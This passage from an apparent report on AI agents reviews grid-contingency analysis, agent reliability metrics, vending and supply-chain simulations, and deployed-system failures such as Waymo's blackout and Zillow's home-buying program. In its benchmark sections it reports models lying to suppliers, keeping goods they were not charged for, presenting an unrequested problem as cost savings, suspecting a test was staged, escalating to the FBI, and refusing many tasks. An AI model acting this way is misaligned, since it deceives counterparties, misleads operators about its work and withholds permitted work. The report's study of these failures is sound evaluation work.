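Agents have also missed dangerous outages when they had far fewer to consider. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, describe AgentiGrid, an agent that runs grid software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In September 2026, they reported testing it with four language models on a synthetic 200-bus Illinois grid with 246 branches. They asked each model to test single-line outages systematically and rank the most critical lines by "cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility".

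All four models found the costliest outage, the loss of a line from a nuclear plant, which raises the cost of generation by 21.6 percent. They did worse on outages that leave no feasible way to run the grid. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found one of these, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it, and all four missed a second. These omissions are false-safe conclusions, which are more serious than errors about cost because such an outage could lead to a blackout.

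Konjicija and Peleš think the models didn't look far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. They also suggest that the models prioritized cost because the prompt mentioned it first. Both explanations are plausible, but every model received the same prompt, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a different order would have helped. Each model also attempted the task only once, so Sonnet's extra miss may have been bad luck.

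The agents didn't need to search, because a program could have checked all 246 branches. Konjicija and Peleš report that a call to a language model takes 20 to 30 seconds and a basic power flow calculation takes 0.02 seconds. A program could therefore run the power flow calculation for every outage in about five seconds. Showing that no feasible plan exists takes a slower calculation called optimal power flow, which looks for the cheapest way to run the grid within its limits. This took about 10 seconds on a 10,000-bus grid in a later test reported in *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026). Even if it took that long on the much smaller Illinois grid, all 246 outages would take 41 minutes.

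GridMind, the agent described at the start of the report, takes this approach. A tool simulates every outage one at a time, and the language model then picks the most critical lines. Jin and colleagues tried six models on a 118-bus grid. Five picked the same five lines and gave a worst overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the lines with another and gave a worst overload of 165 percent. They had no reference ranking, so they couldn't tell which list was right. A fixed formula for ranking the tool's results would at least have produced the same list every time.

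### Solving a different problem from the one set

Konjicija and Peleš also asked the four models to cut generation costs by adjusting the output of each running generator, when the output levels were already the cheapest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they had found no improvement on the cost of $27,564.

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9 and 34.9 percent. These savings came from changing which generators were switched on, a different problem called unit commitment, and were possible because the grid had a lot of spare generation running.

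A cheaper schedule with less spare generation may no longer pass the N-1 test, though an operator could mistake it for an excellent result. Konjicija and Peleš suggest giving the agent clearer definitions of the two problems. As a stricter safeguard, the software could reject any command to switch a generator on or off when the task allows only changes in output.

An agent can also fail before it tests any outages. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (July 2026), Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles tested an early version of AgentiGrid with two language models. They asked it to add a load to the grid and test nearby single outages, then do the same with pairs of outages. It produced no results for either task. With OpenAI's model, the agent spent its effort working out what counts as a contingency and never sent one to the solver. The researchers blame missing helper functions,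 which developers can add. They also warn that earlier tests often used grids with practically unlimited line capacity, so an agent can succeed on them without handling realistic congestion.

### Choosing which short circuits to simulate

A grid can lose stability in the seconds after a short circuit even when calculations show it settling into a safe state. Simulating those seconds is slow, so an agent has more reason to choose carefully which cases to simulate. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten possible short circuits on a 39-bus grid. An agent could look up similar past cases, estimate how severe each new one would be, and then simulate the three it thought were worst. To succeed, it had to pick the three that were actually worst, recognize that one of them makes the grid unstable, and test possible remedies.

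GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten of their runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small Qwen model never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble running the simulator, not because they misjudged the short circuits.

These agents did better than the obvious rule of simulating the three longest short circuits, which would have found two of the worst three but missed the only one that makes the grid unstable. Past cases evidently helped the agents look beyond duration. But there were only ten candidates, so a program could have simulated them all, as Zhang and colleagues did to get the correct answers.

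The agents also tested remedies here, probably because their instructions included that step. They could add up to two synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that support voltage, at three possible sites. On a scale where 1 means unstable, one condenser at bus 26 reduced the severity of the worst case from 1 to about 0.08, but adding a second at bus 4 raised it to 0.93. More equipment can make a grid less secure, so an engineer should simulate each combination before choosing one.

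### Repairing a grid after a failure

GridDebugAgent looks for repairs after something has gone wrong. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues built it with GPT-4o and tested it on 39 cases (*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, 2026). The cases included line outages, overloads, voltage problems and grids for which the power flow calculation found no solution.

The agent examines the grid, makes a change such as lowering a generator's voltage, recalculates the flows and checks for remaining violations. If it finds any, it tries again. For comparison, Rojas and colleagues had a language model propose a single repair without letting it run a simulation or correct its answer.

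| Test grid | Repaired with the loop | Repaired without it | Violations with the loop | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48 → 8 | 48 → 36 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 → 67 | 128 → 122 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321 → 162 | 321 → 317 |

The loop repaired 17 of the 39 cases and cut the number of violations by 52 percent, compared with 3 cases and 4 percent for the single attempt. Rojas and colleagues counted a repair only if the solver found no violations afterwards, so the agent's own claim of success was not enough.

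The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback. The looping agent could take up to 50 steps and combine several changes, while the other model could take only one action. A fairer test would let both make the same number of changes but show the results to only one of them.

The loop also became less effective as the grids got larger. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, where the agent often ran out of steps. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but even the largest of these grids is much smaller than the 10,000-bus model in the later AgentiGrid test.

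### Newer models

Recent models do very well when the task names the failure. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) reports a test in which the company Grid Agents compared its own product, Grid Studio, with other systems on 519 grid tasks. Half the score comes from correct answers backed by evidence that the system studied the right version of the grid. The rest comes from correct answers and near misses.

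Grid Studio scored 99.9 percent. Codex CLI, a general coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 99.4 percent, while the same model without tools scored 40.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 without tools scored 28.3 percent, though it refused 115 tasks and reached its output limit on 170 others.

Seven of the tasks involve double outages. In one, the system has to find which of three named pairs causes the highest loading. All the systems with tools answered all seven correctly. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol got two right and Fable 5.1 got one. Adding up the effects of single outages earns no credit for evidence because it can give the wrong answer, as in the three-line example, where it gave 120 MW instead of 180.

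Agents that wrote their own code still had trouble with large grids. On 109 tasks involving grids with more than 2,000 buses, Codex CLI passed 90 and Grid Studio passed 108. Grid Studio had an advantage, because when a benchmark required a study its tools didn't cover, the company extended the tools and reran the benchmark.

The November AgentiGrid test gave similar results. Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues told agents running on GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 which short circuits to simulate on a 10,000-bus grid. In all 120 sessions, the agents issued the right commands and reached the right verdicts.

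Some of the written reports still contained mistakes. In two sessions, GLM-5.3 reported the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid as the voltage at the bus under study. This made the voltage drop from an added load look like 2.6 percent of the normal voltage instead of 15.9 percent. To catch this error, a program would have to check that each number belonged to the right bus, not only that it appeared in the solver's output.

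Neither test shows whether newer models are better at finding dangerous outages when they can check only a few. Huang and colleagues adapted 15 tasks from PowerAgentBench-SS, but these cover single outages and leave out the search through 1,035 pairs, in which a model that analyzes each pair correctly may still choose the wrong pairs to check.

### When to check everything

A full check is better whenever there is time for it. It covers every failure on the list and gives the same answer each time, while all four models in the September AgentiGrid test missed an outage among just 246 branches. An operator can estimate how long a full check will take by multiplying the number of cases by the time per case, then dividing by the number that can run at once.

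When there are too many cases for that, the next option is a screening method with guarantees. *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013) presents a method that certifies 99.9 percent of double outages as safe on a Polish grid model with about 3,000 buses, leaving 0.1 percent for direct analysis. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) proposes a method for larger combinations of outages, in which the operator sets how reliably it must catch severe ones. None of the agents described above offers such a guarantee.

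An agent's search is most promising for outages involving three or more pieces of equipment, and for simulations too slow to run on every case. Even there, it should first have to beat simple rules that use the same number of checks.

Agents are already more useful for the work around the calculation. They can turn a request into a study, pass results between programs and explain the results. In the November AgentiGrid test, agents found the cheapest way to run the grid after adding a large load, then simulated a short circuit from that starting point. The plan met the voltage limits before the short circuit, but dozens of buses settled slightly above them afterwards, which an engineer who ran only the first program would have missed.

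Agents can also propose grid upgrades, though an optimizer may find cheaper ones. In five studies by Huang and colleagues, an agent designed upgrades that removed every overload caused by a new project. When the agent could call an optimizer, its upgrades still removed the overloads and were 33 to 67 percent cheaper on average.

A sensible arrangement is for fixed software to check and rank the outages, and for the agent to set up the study, explain the results and suggest repairs. The software should then test each repair against the whole contingency list, because a change that fixes one outage can make another worse.

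## Do AI agents give dependable results over repeated runs and long tasks?

Results from single runs, like those in the September AgentiGrid test, may be due to luck. With 95 percent confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

Resource decisions also come in long series, and the chance of at least one failure grows with each task. If an agent succeeds at 95 percent of tasks and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of completing all 20, it would need to succeed at about 99.5 percent of tasks.

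### At least once or every time

Testers who give an agent several tries at a task can report two very different numbers. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that it succeeds every time is p^k, or pass^k. With a success rate of 70 percent per try and five tries, pass@k is 99.8 percent and pass^k is 16.8 percent.

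Pass@k suits jobs where somebody can check the answers and keep a good one. For example, a planner could ask for five delivery schedules and use a program to discard those that break a constraint. When every answer takes effect, pass^k is more suitable. An agent that reorders oxygen for a hospital each morning, for instance, gets only one attempt at each day's order.

### Scoring consistency

To separate predictable failures from random ones, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

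consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

- At a success rate of 50 percent, consistency is (1 − 1)² = 0.
- At 90 percent, it is 0.8² = 0.64.
- At 100 percent, it is 1.

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, as does one that always succeeds, because both get the same result every time. A test's overall score is the average across its tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60 percent chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.04.

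Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will sometimes succeed in four or five of the five runs by luck, so its measured consistency averages 0.2 instead of 0.

The researchers also checked whether an agent takes the same steps and uses a similar amount of computing each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The changing order makes an agent's work harder to audit, though it may not matter if the result is right.

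### Robustness, predictability and safety

Consistency covers repeated runs under the same conditions. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues change the conditions by rewording the instructions, introducing tool failures such as timeouts, or changing data formats. They then divide the new accuracy by the ordinary accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent with reworded instructions scores 0.75.

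The researchers measure predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration compares that confidence with how often the agent succeeds. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and always reports a confidence of 80 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an operator decide which answers to check.

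The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. The most severe violations count as 1, so an agent that commits such a violation in one task out of 100 still scores 0.99.

### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking.

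Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models' runs vary more because large models have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA. Agents became noticeably better at estimating how often they fail (calibration). They also became better at identifying which of their answers were wrong (discrimination) on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their most common violations involved wrong amounts of money.

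Rabanser and colleagues accept that better accuracy alone would make agents consistent, but only if accuracy gets close to 100 percent. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, while under the consistency formula, one with 80 percent accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99 percent accuracy, the score can't fall below 0.96. Even so, an agent with a 1 percent chance of failure on every task would complete 20 in a row only 82 percent of the time.

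Neither benchmark involves managing scarce resources, and developers have released stronger models since the tests. The tests used only one setup for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. Even so, consistency improved slowly, so a higher accuracy score may not mean that an agent is consistent.

### Running a vending machine for months

The calculation for 20 tasks assumes that a failure leaves the next task unaffected. When an agent manages stock over time, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Suppose an agent makes a serious error on 1 percent of days. If it recovers within a day each time, it loses three or four days a year. If it never recovers, it must avoid serious errors all year, and its chance of doing so is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 percent.

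*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well agents avoid and recover from such errors. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers by email, sets prices and tells a helper program when to restock. Each step is easy, but a run can last hundreds of simulated days. The final score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. The table shows some of the results, from five runs per model and one run by a person new to the task.

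| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it made money in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and told the helper to stock the missing products. It then wrongly treated ten days without sales as a business failure and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Checking the storage inventory and waiting for the delivery would have solved the original problem.

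Other runs failed because models forgot orders or got stuck on irrelevant tasks. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when a model's memory filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to be the cause.

### Newer models on the harder version

These models are old, and their successors do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a full year and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 (± $1,074), and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094). According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas models in the original test became less active over time.

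By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, almost four times as much. That figure does not come from a human run. For a real office vending machine, however, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could do much better.

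A newer version of a model isn't always an improvement. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had an average balance of $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. The balance also doesn't show how a model earned its money. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol, which came second at the time with $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. A hospital whose purchasing agent behaved this way could lose a supplier during a shortage.

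Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognized the test, remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. It also placed small orders and negotiated weakly, so it paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. But if a model treats a disruption as staged, its response may not show how it would handle a real one.

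*AutoVend* (2026) describes a test in which agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Four of the five language model agents did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

### A fire at the supplier

Mistakes in a supply chain pass from one company to the next. If a shop orders double because it fears a shortage, its wholesaler may mistake this for a surge in demand and order even more. This tendency for orders to vary more at each step from customer to producer is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification.

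*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested agents on a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, each run by a separate agent. Customers want about 12 units per period, and an order usually takes three periods to arrive. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production from period 5 to period 7 of 12. Two simple programs served as baselines. "Pass-through" orders what its customer ordered, and "base-stock" orders enough to bring its stock up to a target. The table gives the average bullwhip ratio over three games.

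| Agents | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

All three models made the swings larger, mostly by ordering nothing for a while and then placing a big order. The whole chain usually ended up with less money than it did under either program. Every model still filled at least 94 percent of customer orders in every game. But pass-through filled all of them even with the fire, so the disruption was too mild to show whether an agent can prevent a serious shortage.

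Amar then repeated some games with the same customer demand, the same fire and the same instructions. For GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's bullwhip ratio changed enormously:

| Game with fire | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The runs differed only in the randomness of the model's answers. A company that saw only the first run of game 1 would think Luna handled the fire calmly. Three games are also too few to measure the fire's effect. The fire seemed to multiply the factory's bullwhip ratio by six in the second set of runs but made almost no difference in the first.

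In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, mostly because the answer hit a length limit, and the simulator recorded each as an order of zero, as if the model had chosen to order nothing. Amar now counts these failures separately, which is right for judging the model. An operator should count them as failures of the whole system, because a failed call leaves the shelf as empty as a decision to order nothing.

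The three models are small, and a larger one might be steadier. Amar's results still fit those of Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, which compared agents with more than 100 students in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise with four companies in a supply chain. The best setup cut average costs by up to 80 percent compared with the student teams. But agents without special training could still occasionally place orders that made a whole run very expensive. Even with identical customer demand, the differences between runs grew over time and were larger for companies closer to the factory.

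Sampling several answers for each decision didn't remove the problem, so Long and colleagues tried two other remedies. Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain worked best. A fixed budget that blocked panic buying was simpler. Both reduced the number of extreme outcomes, but a budget that suits ordinary weeks could also block the large order that a hospital needs in a surge.

### Preparing for a typhoon that may not come

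An agent can also do harm by overreacting to a warning. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) added an import port to the Beer Game and gave agents a storm forecast that changed as the typhoon approached. Their benchmark supply chain holds extra stock equal to the expected shortage, so a 25 percent chance of losing 40 units would call for 10 extra units.

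The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as the benchmark. In the example, that would be 40 extra units, as if the typhoon were certain to close the port. Most agents also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. On average, the warning raised the cost of every chain run by language models but lowered the cost of the best benchmark.

Ordering more than the expected shortage can be sensible when running out would do far more harm than storing extra stock, as with blood or oxygen. But the extra stock should then produce a saving when the storm hits. Joo and colleagues found no measurable saving for any of the agents' supply chains, even when the port did close.

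### The average, the worst run and the worst 5 percent

An operator comparing agents whose results vary this much has to choose which number to use. Suppose a hospital tests three agents on 100 simulated surges each and counts the patients turned away in each run. Agent A turns away 10 patients in every run. Agent B turns away 2 per run in 95 runs and 100 per run in the other five. Agent C turns away 5 per run in 99 runs and 100 in the remaining one.

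| Agent | Average | Worst run | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6.9 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 5.95 | 100 | 24 |

Ranking by average puts C first and A last, because many good runs can offset a disaster. That's reasonable for storage costs, which a company can recover in a better month, but not when patients go without a bed they need.

Comparing agents by their worst run shows the disasters but makes B and C look equally bad, although B has disasters five times as often. The worst result also depends on the number of runs. Five runs of agent B would include no disaster 77 percent of the time, and an agent's worst result can never improve with more runs. Backlund and Petersson point out that this gave their human player an advantage, since the player's single run counted as both the average and the worst.

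The average of the worst 5 percent of runs, which risk analysts call conditional value at risk, reflects both how bad the disasters are and how often they occur. It is the best of the three measures for comparing agents in high-stakes work, but it requires many runs. With five runs, or even 20, the worst 5 percent is at most a single run. To average 20 bad runs, researchers need 400 runs in total. A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs, so 400 runs would cost about $42,000 or $324,000. Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar, so researchers can repeat simpler simulations with small models far more times on the same budget.

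Even this measure can understate a very rare disaster. Agent C's 24 is the average of one run with 100 patients turned away and four ordinary runs with 5 each. A hospital should also set a maximum acceptable number of patients turned away, such as 50, and report how often each agent exceeds it. Agent A never exceeds 50, C does in 1 percent of surges, and B does in 5 percent. The runs should all be surges, because in a sample of mostly ordinary weeks, most of the worst 5 percent would be ordinary weeks too.

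## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

The supply-chain agents in the last section failed only in simulations. Failures in real use can expose parts of a system that simulators tend to leave out, such as the people who answer the phones. The cases below come from robotaxis, vaccination, home buying and hospital admissions.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can enter the intersection without human approval. If a car's software is uncertain, the car stops, sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

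On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars sat waiting at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

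The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in those 11 hours, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo reports that more than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This fits the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a March 2026 hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The authority also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

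Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Why cars that cope alone can fail together

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. The trouble came when many cars requested confirmation at once. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this, because the car would have stopped, received a quick answer and driven on.

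Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds of a worker's time. The workers can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 39 requests arrive each minute, and about 20 cars are waiting at any moment. If the cars ask much more often, the workers can't keep up, and the waits grow until the cars send only 80 requests a minute. If each car drives for T minutes between requests and then waits W minutes for an answer:

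800 / (T + W) = 80, so W = 10 − T.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 20 |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 160 |
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 480 |

Halving the driving time from 8 minutes to 4 triples the number of cars blocking the road. More tests of single cars wouldn't have revealed this, because even 30,000 successful crossings by cars on their own don't show what happens when hundreds of cars share the same staff. The example's staffing, one remote assistant for every 20 cars, is invented. In a February 2026 reply to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly one for every 43 cars.

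The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. The blackout also hit Waymo's facilities, which is why the company had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

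Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this. The cars use machine learning to drive, and they recognized most of the dark signals correctly. The problem was a fixed procedure for asking for help, with too few people to answer the requests. Simulating a district with every traffic light off could have exposed this problem, but only if the simulation included the whole fleet and the remote staff.

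Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blackout area on the cars' maps, so that the cars send fewer requests. These changes deal with dark traffic signals, but the next mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026, had a different trigger. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants are too few if 100 cars get stuck at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and nobody has shown publicly how much lost connections contributed.

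San Francisco's mayor then asked the state to require proof that driverless cars can handle large-scale incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The mayor also cited reports that the manual controls for emergency workers had not worked as designed.

### Stanford's first vaccine doses

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a hand-written scoring formula, without machine learning, to rank its staff for the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of Stanford's about 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who often treat COVID patients, as Caroline Chen reported for ProPublica in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

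*This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (Guo and Hao, 2020) describes Stanford's vaccine formula. Staff got more points the older they were, plus extra points if they were under 25 or over 65. They also got points based on how common infections were in their job and department. No factor measured contact with COVID patients. According to Chen, a chief resident told colleagues that they had lost out because they were young and had no assigned location to enter into the formula.

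A what-if check on a few typical staff could have caught this within minutes. Suppose a simpler formula adds a person's age divided by 100 to a location risk between 0 and 1. A 60-year-old administrator in a low-risk office (0.1) scores 0.7, while a 30-year-old resident with a blank location scores 0.3. If a tester then moves the resident from an office to a COVID ward, the location is still blank and the score stays at 0.3, which makes the fault obvious.

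But the check works only with real records. If a tester made up a resident and typed in "COVID ward", with a risk of 0.9, the score would be 1.2 and the formula would look fine. A score also doesn't show who gets a dose, since that depends on everyone else's scores. The surest check would have been to run the formula on the full staff list and count the doses by job. Even somebody who knew nothing about the formula would have noticed that 1,300 doctors were getting only seven doses.

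Residents were a large and familiar group, so they were an edge case only in the formula's data. They protested the day after they learned of the plan, and Stanford apologized and promised to revise it. The direct harm was a delay in protecting doctors at high risk of infection.

### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It set its offers using machine-learning models that forecast each house's sale price months ahead. In 2021, house prices rose unusually fast, and then the growth slowed.

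In its third-quarter 2021 shareholder letter, Zillow wrote that its price forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by much more than it had modeled as possible. Earlier that year, houses had sold for more than Zillow expected, which raised its profits. By autumn, it had paid more for many houses than it expected to sell them for. The earlier profits were already a sign that the forecasts could miss by a wide margin.

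The size of Zillow's loss depended on how many houses it bought as well as on its forecast error. It bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. If a company pays 5 percent too much for $300,000 houses, it loses $15,000 on each. That comes to $1.5 million on 100 houses and $150 million on 10,000.

A company might hope that its errors will cancel out over many houses. Errors about single houses, such as a damp wall that nobody noticed, mostly do. An error about the whole market doesn't. If s is the typical error for a single house, c is the typical error shared by all of them, and n is the number of houses, the typical error in the average price is:

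√(c² + s²/n).

If price estimates have an independent error of 10 percent on each house and a shared error of 5 percent across all houses, the typical error in the average estimate is 5.1 percent for 100 houses and 5.0 percent for 10,000. Buying 100 times as many houses hardly reduces the error but multiplies the money at risk by 100. Waymo had a similar problem when one blackout affected hundreds of its cars at once.

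Fast growth may also have made forecasting harder. In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new purchases because it had a backlog of houses to renovate and resell. The longer a house waits, the further ahead the model has to forecast. In a lawsuit, investors alleged that Zillow had raised offers above what its models suggested to buy more houses. If that's true, some of the overpayment came from managers' choices and not from the forecasts.

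Zillow needed to ask a what-if question about its plan, such as how much it would lose if every house's forecast were 5 or 10 percent too high at the same time. It could then have limited the number of houses it held so that it could afford the loss. Testing each house's forecast against its sale price could not have shown this risk.

Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million that quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next. It closed the program and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, considered adjusting the models and carrying on, but told investors it would be naive to assume that such surprises wouldn't happen again.

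### A disputed death in Brazil

In May 2026, the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais introduced Core-MG, a platform that calculates priority scores from clinical data to help decide which patients get hospital beds first. In June, a 32-year-old woman died hours after she reached intensive care. Futurism reports that her sister said the platform had scored her at 6.8 when she should have been a 10, and that it didn't allow a higher rating. The state denied that the system had failed in her case and said that physicians assess patients.

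It isn't clear that AI produced the score. In March 2026, the state government announced in Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões* that AI would help sort cases and direct patients between hospitals. But the government's later descriptions of Core-MG mention required fields, clinical protocols and priority indicators without linking the score to AI. The score could come from a fixed formula like Stanford's.

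The launch drew other complaints. At a hearing in July, a legislator said the state had shown no tests proving that the platform was safe, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026). The state health council said the health department hadn't followed its advice to start in regions with less demand. A doctor who helps allocate beds said patients had gone to hospitals that weren't equipped to treat them. The city of Juiz de Fora sued the state and blamed a poor transfer of data from the old platform, according to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026).

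The state defends the platform by saying that waits got shorter and deaths fell 36 percent from the same period a year earlier (Agência Minas, *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*). This is weak evidence that the platform saved lives, because the two periods may have differed in patients, outbreaks and number of beds. Even if deaths fell overall, the platform could still have given individual patients the wrong priority. Prosecutors complained that they couldn't see how many patients had died while waiting for a bed.

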